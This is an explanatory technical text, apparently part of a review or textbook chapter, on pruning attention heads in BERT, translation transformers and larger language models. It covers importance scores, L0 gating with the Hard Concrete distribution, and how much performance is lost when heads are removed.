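Disabling either head in the fine-tuned models did not lower accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks. The paper concludes that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this semantic information. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the heads were disabled separately and either one could have made up for the loss of the other. It also tested only the GLUE tasks, which may not require much knowledge of who did what to whom.

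### Removing every head of one type

If similar heads can replace one another, testing whether BERT needs what they do requires removing all of them together. Guan, Leng and Li (2020) did this in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, using BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 384 heads. They fine-tuned the model for SQuAD, where it marks the words in a passage that answer a question, and did not retrain it after removing heads.

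They grouped the heads with a clustering algorithm instead of by hand. The algorithm sorted the heads into four types using 21 numbers for each head: its average attention weight on the current token, on tokens at each of 16 ranges of distance, on each of the two kinds of marker, on commas, and on full stops. Dense heads spread their attention widely, diagonal heads attend to nearby tokens, vertical heads attend to markers and punctuation, and mixed heads combine the dense and vertical patterns. The intact model had an accuracy of 82.85%.

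| Type of head | Share of heads | Mostly found in | Accuracy when zeroed | Accuracy with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | First layers | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Diagonal | 26% | Almost all layers | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Middle layers | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Vertical | 13% | Upper layers | 81.42% | 53.17% |

Zeroing all the diagonal heads broke the model, while zeroing all the vertical heads lowered performance by less than 1.5 points. The number of heads can't explain the difference, because zeroing the dense heads, which are about as numerous as the diagonal ones, lowered performance by only three points. Position in the network might explain part of it. Diagonal heads occur at nearly every depth, so removing them disrupts processing throughout the network, whereas vertical heads are mostly near the top. Zeroing equally many random heads from the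 same layers would have separated the effect of position from that of head type, but Guan and colleagues did not include this comparison.

Blocking the diagonal heads in BERT-large from attending within a sentence cut accuracy to about 17%, but blocking them from attending across sentences left it at 82.29%. BERT-large evidently depends on these heads for local information. This is consistent with the finding that BERT-base can lose the attention patterns of one layer, since the other layers still have diagonal heads.

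Removing the mixed and vertical heads together lowers the score more than the separate losses would suggest. Zeroing the mixed heads lowered it by 9.5 points and zeroing the vertical heads by 1.4, but zeroing both lowered it by 26. The vertical heads look almost useless until the mixed heads, which also attend to markers, are removed.

The table also shows that uniform attention did more damage than zeroing for all four types of head, even though it keeps information flowing. The gap was very large for the mixed heads. For the vertical heads, accuracy was 53% with uniform attention and 81% with zeroing.

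The likely reason is that some heads normally output almost nothing. If we add a marker with value vector (0, 0) to the three-token example, a vertical head might put a weight of 0.97 on the marker and 0.01 on each word, and output (0.06, 0.06). Zeroing the head barely changes this. Uniform attention over the four tokens raises the output to (1.5, 1.5), 25 times as large, and adds it to every token, which gives later layers input they never received in training.

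For the same reason, uniform attention should do the least harm to a head that already spreads its weights evenly. In BERT-large, such heads are concentrated in the first layers. If BERT-base is similar, this may partly explain why Kovaleva and colleagues could disable its first layer with so little harm.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Current language models have heads that resemble BERT's vertical ones. Many of their heads put most of their weight on the first token of the input, often a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts most of its weight there outputs almost nothing.

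Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested whether these sink heads are dispensable. They scored every head in models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families by its average attention weight on the first token, then zeroed heads one at a time. Zeroing a high-scoring head had almost no effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Zeroing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, and for some of them accuracy fell. The sink heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, much like the vertical heads in BERT-large.

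They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1% for Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

Multiple-choice tests understate the damage, though. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps to solve, pruning at 12.5% cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86.1% to 31.7%, while Gemma-3-12B's fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. A head that doesn't affect which of four answers a model picks may still matter when the model has to write out a solution, because an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

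Attention to the first token is also an imperfect sign that a head is idle. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared it with 11 other signs in 14 models. For each input they zeroed the heads that looked inactive, so the removed heads could change from one question to the next. They could zero an average of 4.6% of heads chosen by first-token attention while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other signs for each model, they could zero an average of 12.2%.

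Some of that gap comes from picking the best of 11 alternatives for each model. But one alternative, the average size of a head's output relative to others in its layer, ranked among the top three signs for 13 of the 14 models. This makes sense because zeroing a head removes its output. A head can have a small output without attending to the first token, and a head that attends mostly to the first token can still pass on something useful from the rest of the input.

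The two groups' results are compatible for Llama-3.1-8B, which both tested. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 8.6% of its heads, chosen by the first-token criterion, before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. Sok and colleagues pruned it at 12.5% and lost 1.9 points.

Sok and colleagues also removed all attention from 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, starting with the layers that attended most to the first token, but kept the feed-forward networks. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8% to 33.1%, close to chance.

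## How many heads can go at once without retraining?

Because heads can compensate for one another, we can't infer how many heads a whole model can lose from results for single heads and single layers. To find out, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model by importance and zeroed more and more of them, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from BERT on MNLI, before performance dropped noticeably.

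### Two heads that carry the same signal

Suppose that a model needs a signal of at least 1 to answer a question correctly, and that two heads each supply 1.5. Let the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, be the amount by which the signal falls short:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; 1 - 1.5\,\xi_1 - 1.5\,\xi_2).$$

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 3.0 | 0 |
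| Zeroed | Kept | 1.5 | 0 |
| Kept | Zeroed | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zeroed | Zeroed | 0 | 1 |

Losing either head costs nothing, and losing both costs everything.

Real models contain groups of heads that are partly redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, and looked for heads that favour an answer from general knowledge when it conflicts with the image. Qwen-VL 7B had 21 of them. Removing all 21 changed the model's answer to some questions, but for 85.5% of those questions no single removal changed it. Single removals did weaken the model's preference for the original answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so redundancy varies between models.

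Removing a head can also change how other heads behave. GPT-2, an early language model, has "name mover" heads that help it complete a sentence with the right person's name. When researchers remove them, a backup head becomes active, and heads that normally work against the name movers have less effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition between heads already exists in the intact model. The score after a removal reflects these changes in other heads as well as the loss of the removed head.

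### Estimating the cost of removing a head

The only certain way to find the best heads to remove is to test every combination, but BERT-base's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Michel and colleagues instead gave each head an importance score, which estimates how much the loss would change if the head's mask variable $\xi_h$ went from 1 to 0.

For one input $x$, the exact change is $\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=1)$. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces the curve of the loss with its tangent at $\xi_h = 1$ and follows that straight line down to 0:

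$$\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=0) \approx \mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h=1) + (0-1)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}.$$

The estimated change is therefore $-\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \xi_h$. The importance score is its average size over many inputs:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|.$$

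The second form follows from the chain rule, because $\xi_h$ multiplies the head's output. A head gets a high score if its output is large and points in a direction that affects the loss.

This method is faster because it scores all the heads at once, using one forward pass and one backward pass over each input, as in ordinary training. Exact measurement would take one forward pass for the intact model and another for each head, or 289 passes per input for the translation model.

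The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If removing a head raises the loss by 2 on one sentence and lowers it by 2 on another, the plain average is zero, the same as for an idle head. The average of the absolute values is 2. Michel and colleagues found this step crucial. However, a head that hurts performance on every input also gets a high score, so the procedure keeps some heads that the model might be better off without.

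They also normalised the scores within each layer, dividing each by the square root of the sum of the layer's squared scores. For example, scores of 3 and 4 in one layer become 0.6 and 0.8, as do scores of 0.3 and 0.4 in another. Without this step, pruning would remove both heads from the second layer before removing any from the first.

The recommendation came from *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), which used the same kind of score to prune a type of network common in image recognition. Within single layers, the scores correlated well with the true effects of removal (0.63 to 0.95). Across the whole network, the correlation was only 0.14 because the raw scores ranked the early layers too high. Normalisation raised the correlation to 0.73.

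But normalisation also hides important differences between layers. Reducing the translation model's last cross-attention layer to one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, yet this layer's squared scores have the same total as those of a decoder layer that could be reduced to one head without any loss. The cross-attention layer's weaker heads can therefore rank below the stronger heads of a layer that contributes little.

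A tangent is also reliable only for small changes, and removing a head is a large one. In the two-head example, the loss is flat when both heads are present, so both get a score of zero and would be among the first pruned. Recalculating the scores after removing one head wouldn't help, because the loss is still flat at a signal of 1.5, even though the model fails once the second head is removed too.

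### Pruning in steps of 10%

Michel and colleagues estimated the scores on news articles from 2009 to 2012 for the translation model and on training examples for BERT. They then ranked all the heads in each model in a single list and zeroed them 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, testing the model after each step. They didn't change any other weights. Because they scored the heads and tested the model on different text, these results avoid the selection problem of the first one-head experiments.

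| Model and task | Heads removed without noticeable loss | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-big, English to French | 20% | 58 of 288 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 40% | 58 of 144 |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 50% | 72 of 144 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 50% | 72 of 144 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 60% | 86 of 144 |

In CoLA, a GLUE task not described so far, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

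Beyond these limits, scores fell sharply on both translation and MNLI. Leaving one head in every attention layer would mean removing about 94% of the translation model's heads or 92% of BERT's, and neither model could lose that many without retraining or a substantial drop in score. The effects of removing heads evidently compound, because most of these layers could be reduced to one head with little loss when the rest of the model was intact.

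The limits are approximate. Michel and colleagues read them off curves with one point for every 10% of heads, and "noticeable" is their own judgement, not based on a significance test. MRPC has a small validation set, so a drop of a point or two would be hard to detect. The high limit for SST-2 is plausible because a few strongly positive or negative words are often enough to tell whether a film review is favourable, whereas MNLI requires the model to compare two sentences.

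Michel and colleagues also tried ranking the heads by how much BLEU or accuracy changed when each one was removed alone. This took longer than using the gradient score and gave worse results, even though the ranking came from the same data they used for testing. A reviewer of their paper found this puzzling, since the goal of pruning is to preserve BLEU and accuracy. One likely reason is that most single removals in the translation model changed BLEU by 0.10 or less, so the order of those heads was largely noise. The gradient score uses the loss on every input, which registers changes too small to alter a translation or an answer.

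### Cross-attention reaches its limit first

Michel and colleagues also pruned heads from each of the translation model's three types of attention separately, leaving the other two intact. The model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of its encoder or decoder self-attention heads. Removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads made performance collapse.

The model has 96 attention heads of each type. It could still translate with about 19 self-attention heads of one type, or roughly three per layer, but needed at least 38 cross-attention heads. This is consistent with the one-head experiment, where the largest performance drop by far came in the last cross-attention layer.

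A score of 30 is about six points below the intact model's 36.05. Readers would almost certainly notice a gap that large, based on the comparison with human judgements described earlier. The paper's description of these translations as "reasonable" is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that 80% of the self-attention heads are redundant.

### How much faster is a pruned model?

Zeroing a head doesn't by itself save time, because the computer still does the calculations. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) zeroed half the heads in several language models, with results ranging from a small slowdown to a speedup of about 3.5%. To save more time, researchers have to remove the heads' matrices from the model.

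Michel and colleagues did this with half of BERT's heads. An early version of their paper reported that BERT became 81% faster when it processed one example at a time, but barely any faster when it processed 32 together. Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face then tried to reproduce the work, and his attempt led Michel and colleagues to find a bug in their speed comparison.

The corrected results reverse the pattern. The speed gain was at most 17.5%, and almost nothing at small batch sizes, probably because a graphics processor working on only a few examples has unused capacity. Removing half the heads would therefore do little to speed up a model that serves one user at a time.

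### When do heads become dispensable?

To see how this redundancy develops, Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-to-English translation model with eight heads per attention step. They repeated the pruning experiment after every epoch, or full pass through the training data, and compared each pruned model with the unpruned model from the same epoch.

When heads were pruned after only one or two epochs of training, the BLEU score fell roughly in proportion to the number removed, so removing 10% of the heads lowered it by about 10%. From epoch 10 onward, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score. In his later article, Michel writes that the split between useful and redundant heads starts to appear by epoch 3.

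The paper concludes that heads start out about equally important and that the important ones emerge early in training, though not immediately. But the heads may already differ in importance in the first epochs, when the importance scores don't identify the most important ones. Removing heads one at a time at each epoch would help distinguish these explanations.

The standard here is also looser than for the 20% and 40% limits. If a model scores 30 BLEU, keeping 85–90% of that means losing 3 to 4.5 points. Because the experiment followed only one small model, it can't show when redundancy appears in larger ones.

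### Where "70–90%" goes wrong

Some later accounts give much higher limits. Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that Michel and colleagues showed "70-90% of attention heads in BERT are removable with minimal performance loss". Their conclusion repeats the range as a finding about attention heads in general.

The original paper doesn't support removing 90% of BERT-base's heads without retraining, which would leave 14, barely more than one per layer. Its highest limit for BERT is 60%, on SST-2, and its introduction states that most heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance.

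The error may come from confusing single removals with joint ones. When Michel and colleagues removed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time, 88 of the removals (92%) made no significant difference. This doesn't mean the model could lose all 88 heads together, and Kadem and Zheng themselves describe this problem with redundant components elsewhere in the review.

The 20% and 40% limits attracted less attention than the finding that one head can be enough for a layer. A reviewer of Michel and colleagues' paper called the limits the main takeaway, but "much less surprising and exciting" than the one-head finding.

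### Removing heads from larger models

Removing heads together still degrades more recent models. Dewage and colleagues tested five models with five ways of scoring heads and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the lowest perplexity from any of the five methods.

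| Model | 12.5% of heads zeroed | 25% zeroed | 50% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 8.2 | 11.8 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 7.3 | 10.3 | 42.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 13.3 | 54.1 |

*Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that predicts hidden words, so its figures are not comparable with those of the other models.*

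Increasing the share of heads pruned from 25% to 50% multiplied perplexity by about 2.7 for LLaMA-3-8B and by more than four for each of the other models. A gradient score similar to Michel and colleagues' gave the best result in 8 of the 15 cases, so their basic approach still works reasonably well.

Head removals can interact strongly. When the gradient score was used to choose which heads to remove, Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 93.6 after losing 12.5% of its heads, but only 13.3 after losing 25%. Both sets come from the bottom of a ranking, so the larger set should include the smaller one. Removing more heads seems to have undone most of the damage from the first removals, although each figure comes from a single run.

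RoBERTa-large also did worse on some GLUE tasks than Michel and colleagues' results for BERT might suggest. When Dewage and colleagues zeroed half its heads after fine-tuning, every method they reported scored 47.3% on RTE, no better than guessing. On MRPC, one method kept an F1 score of 81.4, but the scores of three others collapsed. Which heads are removed evidently matters a great deal at this level of pruning.

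The heads' position in the network matters too. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) removed attention from the top eight of LLaMA3.1-8B's 32 layers, a quarter of its heads, without retraining any weights. Their method deletes the query and key matrices but keeps the value and output matrices, so each token receives its own value vector instead of an average over other tokens. They then multiply the result by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, chosen separately for each layer to minimize perplexity.

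| LLaMA3.1-8B | Six tests with a choice of answers | Five tests with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.6% | 43.1% |
| Top eight layers pruned, no rescaling | 60.4% | 3.4% |
| Top eight layers pruned, with rescaling | 64.0% | 31.1% |

Without rescaling, removing attention from the bottom eight layers instead of the top eight lowered the average score on the first group of tests to 32.7%. Liu and Liu's explanation is that token vectors grow more alike in the upper layers, so attention there does little more than average similar vectors.

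The values of $\alpha$ suggest why rescaling helps so much. The best $\alpha$ was 0 in three of the eight layers, which zeroes every head in the layer, and 0.1 or 0.2 in four others. As with uniform attention in BERT-large, passing on unfamiliar output did more damage than passing on almost none.

Even with rescaling, accuracy fell much further on written answers than on multiple-choice questions, as it did when Sok and colleagues removed heads that attend to the first token. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped from 49.7% to 36.2%. Liu and Liu likewise attribute this to errors that build up over a long answer. The pruned model was about 4% faster on inputs of 1,024 tokens and 16.7% faster on inputs of 65,536.

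### Redundant for which purpose?

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed a much larger share of heads from GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200. They froze the model's weights and learned an on/off gate for each head, training the gates together to close as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. Each step measures the loss with all the currently closed heads missing, so the method accounts for the combined effect of removing them, unlike scoring heads separately.

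The final selection zeroed 729 heads, or 61%, and perplexity on separate WikiText articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Zeroing 729 heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82. So a model can sometimes lose most of its heads without retraining, if the researcher chooses the right combination for a particular kind of text.

The improvement probably comes from adapting the model to that kind of text. GPT-2-XL learned from a wide range of web pages, and choosing which of its 1,200 heads to keep can fit it to Wikipedia without changing its weights. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they removed only 558 heads, and the set was different.

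They also measured how well the pruned models could reproduce their training data. They gave GPT-2-XL the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The intact model did so for 5,540 passages. With the 729 heads chosen on WikiText removed, it did so for only 473, a drop of 91.5%.

The model may still store the other passages, because the test always took the most likely next token and counted a single wrong token as a failure. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that other ways of prompting or sampling might still recover the text. But pruning did weaken the memorisation. On memorised passages, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86, while on other text it fell from 2.02 to 1.76.

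Removing the 729 heads improved the model's perplexity on Wikipedia, but the model lost exact recall of more than 90% of the passages it had memorised.

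## How does gated pruning decide which heads to keep?

Voita and colleagues pruned translation models by giving each head a gate and adding a penalty for each gate that stayed open. Roughly, a head was kept if it lowered the model's loss by more than the penalty. In one model, they removed nearly half the heads with no loss of BLEU, whereas Michel and colleagues could zero only about 20% of the heads in their already trained translation model.

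### Why a simple count of heads doesn't work

A gate has the same value for every sentence, so closing it removes the head for good. Without a penalty, nothing would push the gates towards zero, because even a slightly useful head lowers the loss. The natural penalty is the number of gates that are not zero, which mathematicians call the $L_0$ norm:

$$L_0(g_1,\dots,g_h) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathbb{1}[g_i \neq 0].$$

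For gates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the $L_0$ norm is 2.

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but this count of nonzero gates has no useful gradient. If a gate falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the count stays the same. It changes only when the gate reaches exactly 0, where it jumps and so has no slope either.

A penalty on the size of the gates could be minimized by gradient descent, but it would also shrink the gates of useful heads. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) describes avoiding this shrinkage as an advantage of the $L_0$ norm, which penalizes all nonzero values equally. With a penalty on size, the model could also avoid most of the penalty without removing any heads, because a gate of 0.1 with an output matrix ten times as large gives the same result as a gate of 1 with the original matrix.

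### The Hard Concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues solve this by making the gates random during training. Each gate has some probability of being open, and the penalty is the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of open gates. This sum changes smoothly, unlike the actual count.

This solves the problem for the penalty but not for the model's ordinary loss. If each gate were either 0 or 1, a small change in its probability would usually leave the drawn value unchanged, so the loss would provide no gradient for that draw. The method needs random values that change smoothly with a learned parameter but can still be exactly 0.

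The Hard Concrete distribution produces such values in three steps. The first takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and combines it with the gate's learned parameter, $\log\alpha$:

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The second step stretches this range so that it runs from a number $\gamma$ just below 0 to a number $\zeta$ just above 1. The third cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1:

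$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})).$$

The constant $\beta$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the values gather at the two ends. In all their experiments, Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. With these constants and a parameter of 0, three draws might look like this:

| Random number $u$ | $s$ | Stretched value | Gate |
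|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

All the randomness is in $u$, which doesn't depend on the parameter. So for the second draw we can calculate how far a slightly higher parameter would have moved the gate, and this gives the loss a gradient with respect to the parameter. The first and third draws give no gradient, because small changes to the parameter leave those gates at 0 or 1. But Voita and colleagues draw new gate values for each batch of training sentences, so over many batches the parameter still gets a gradient from some of the draws.

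The probability that a gate is open has a simple formula:

$$P(g \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

With the constants above, this is the sigmoid of $\log\alpha + 1.60$. Here are the results for three heads with parameters of −3, 0 and 3:

| Gate parameter | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | Chance of being open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
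| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The penalty counts these as 0.20 + 0.83 + 0.99, or about 2.02 heads. If the second parameter falls from 0 to −1, the count drops to about 1.83, so the penalty now has a gradient that can be used in training.

### The price of a head

The full objective adds this count to the translation loss:

$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\mathrm{xent}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr).$$

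Here $\theta$ stands for the transformer's ordinary weights and $\phi$ for the gate parameters. $L_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token. $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping one head open. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the three gates in the example add a total penalty of 0.202.

Voita and colleagues minimized this objective with different values of $\lambda$ to get models with different numbers of heads. Most gates ended up almost certainly open or closed. The objective doesn't explicitly reward a gate for reaching 1, and Voita and colleagues credit the random noise with pushing gates away from middle values. At test time each gate is set to 0 or 1, whichever is more probable, which leaves an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

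Gates can handle duplicate heads, which defeated the importance score. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for a loss of 0, and that the loss is 1 without both. If we ignore middle values and let the gates be open with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the objective is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + \lambda(p_1+p_2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.2 if both heads are kept, 0.1 if one is kept, and 1 if neither is. Training starts with both gates nearly open, so the penalty pushes both toward closing. Once one gate has less than a 90% chance of being open, the model depends more on the other head, whose gate starts to open again. The first gate then closes. The method correctly keeps one head, but because the two are equally good, which one it keeps is random.

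### Pruning only the encoder

In their first pruning experiments, Voita and colleagues put gates only on the 48 encoder heads and froze the decoder so it couldn't compensate for pruned heads. For example, an encoder head might add information about the previous word to each source word's vector. If that head were pruned, a trainable decoder could learn to get the previous word through cross-attention instead. The head would then look dispensable even though the model still needed the information it had provided. With the decoder frozen, the pruned encoder has to produce vectors that the original decoder can use.

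They trained one English-to-Russian model on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and another on 6 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads, the WMT model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. The subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads. Both losses are smaller than 0.27 BLEU, a difference at which Kocmi and colleagues found that human judges were no better than chance at picking the higher-scoring system.

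With only four heads left across six layers, at least two of the subtitle model's encoder layers had no attention. Subtitles probably need fewer heads because they are short, at about 8 tokens per sentence compared with 24 for WMT, so the encoder has less context to combine.

### Pruning all three types of attention

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads and trained the whole model. They also trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

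| Data | Encoder / decoder / cross-attention heads | Share of all heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 100% | 29.6 (full model) | |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 52% | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 40% | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 / 13 / 15 | 25% | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 18% | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 100% | 32.4 (full model) | |
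| OpenSubtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 72% | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| OpenSubtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 42% | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 19% | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The WMT model's score fell by 0.24 BLEU with 40% of its heads left and by 0.7 with 18% left. The subtitle model scored about the same at all three levels of pruning. Its best pruned score came from the smallest version, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths of a point are noise.

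Every model trained from scratch scored lower than its pruned counterpart, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few of them. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, because a pruned model also keeps all the full model's other weights, including its feed-forward networks, and has had more training in total.

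The gap is also fairly small. Trained with 26 heads from the start, the WMT model came within 1.2 BLEU of the full model, and the subtitle model came within 0.6 with 28. The models therefore didn't need most of the heads to score close to the full model, whether or not they had them during training.

Pruning removed encoder heads first in both models and generally kept cross-attention heads longest. Decoder self-attention was nearly as important as cross-attention on WMT, but only slightly more important than encoder attention on the short subtitles. Michel and colleagues also found cross-attention to be highly important. The order of the other two types is less certain, because their model's performance fell least when a decoder self-attention layer was cut to a single head.

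In the decoder, self-attention heads survived mostly in the lower layers and cross-attention heads in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers mainly model the target language, while the higher layers mainly draw on the source sentence. This fits Michel and colleagues' finding that their model performed much worse when its last cross-attention layer kept only one head.

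### Other translation models

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Pruning Method for Neural Networks*, made gates trainable without randomness. Their gate is a step function $b(w)$, equal to 1 if its parameter $w$ is at least 0 and equal to 0 otherwise. A step function has no useful slope, so they add a tiny sawtooth:

$$\tilde{b}(w) = b(w) + \frac{Mw - \lfloor Mw \rfloor}{M}\,g(w).$$

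The brackets round $Mw$ down to a whole number, and $g(w)$ is the slope the researcher chooses for the gate. With $M = 100{,}000$ and $g(w) = 1$, the sawtooth adds at most 0.00001 to the gate, but its slope is 1 almost everywhere. The model therefore runs with gates that are practically 0 or 1, while training updates $w$ as if the gates changed steadily with it.

The paper's first version tested the method only on image classification. A revised version added English-to-German translation, where the full model scored 27.32 BLEU. A model with 56 of its 144 heads, which the paper rounds down to 38%, scored 27.14, a loss of 0.18.

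Of the surviving heads, 11 were in the encoder, 20 in decoder self-attention and 25 in cross-attention. Voita and colleagues' WMT model had nearly the same split at a similar size, with 12, 21 and 25, even though it translated into a different language and used a different kind of gate. In a more lightly pruned model, Kim and colleagues kept all 48 cross-attention heads but only 30 encoder heads. The balance between the three types seems fairly stable for this architecture.

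Even more heads can be pruned from a deeper encoder. In *Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation*, Hsu, Garg and colleagues (2020) applied Voita and colleagues' method to English-to-German models with 12 encoder layers and a single decoder layer.

| Model | Encoder heads | Cross-attention heads | Decoder self-attention heads | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoder | 96 | 8 | 8 | 29.2 |
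| Standard decoder, pruned | 22 | 7 | 8 | 29.0 |
| Recurrent unit in the decoder | 96 | 8 | none | 28.9 |
| Recurrent unit in the decoder, pruned | 18 | 8 | none | 28.6 |

*In the last two models, a simpler component that reads the target words one by one replaces decoder self-attention.*

Pruning removed 77% and 81% of the two models' encoder heads, but only one of the 16 cross-attention heads across both models. Each model has a single decoder layer, so its eight cross-attention heads are the decoder's only access to the source sentence.

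Extra training may have helped the pruned models. Hsu and colleagues trained the originals for 50,000 updates and the pruned versions for another 100,000 to 150,000. Without a full model trained for equally long, we can't tell how much removing the heads lowered BLEU. This matters less for Voita and colleagues' results, because they started from converged models.

Pruning also made the model only slightly faster, raising its speed advantage over an ordinary transformer from 82% to 84% on a GPU and from 103% to 109% on a CPU. Removing encoder heads saves little time because the encoder processes the whole source sentence at once, while the decoder runs again for every word it produces.

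### Pruning early in training

If models learn better with many heads but need few of them afterwards, the extra heads might be removable partway through training. Behnke and Heafield (2020) tried this in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, building on the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach similar quality when trained on its own.

Researchers removed up to three-quarters of the heads from Transformer-big early in training, which lowered BLEU by an average of 0.1 for Turkish-to-English translation. The pruned model translated 1.5 times as fast. But searching for the right heads made training longer, so the method saves computation only if the finished model translates enough text.

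They also pruned an English-to-German "student" model, a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. Although such models have already lost much of their surplus capacity, removing 75% of this one's encoder attention lowered its BLEU score by only 0.2 and made it 10% faster.

Like Voita and colleagues, Behnke and Heafield note that removing heads before training lowers quality. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this. They trained their translation model from scratch, apparently with the gates already in place. It had 144 heads available during training and lost only 0.18 BLEU. Voita and colleagues' from-scratch model of almost the same size had only 58 heads available and lost 0.65 BLEU against its full version.

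### Choosing heads without retraining the model

Unlike Michel and colleagues' method, gated pruning learns which heads to keep and usually lets the other weights adapt. *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models* (McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil, 2019) tested learned selection alone by training Hard Concrete gates on BERT for up to one pass through the training data while keeping all other weights fixed.

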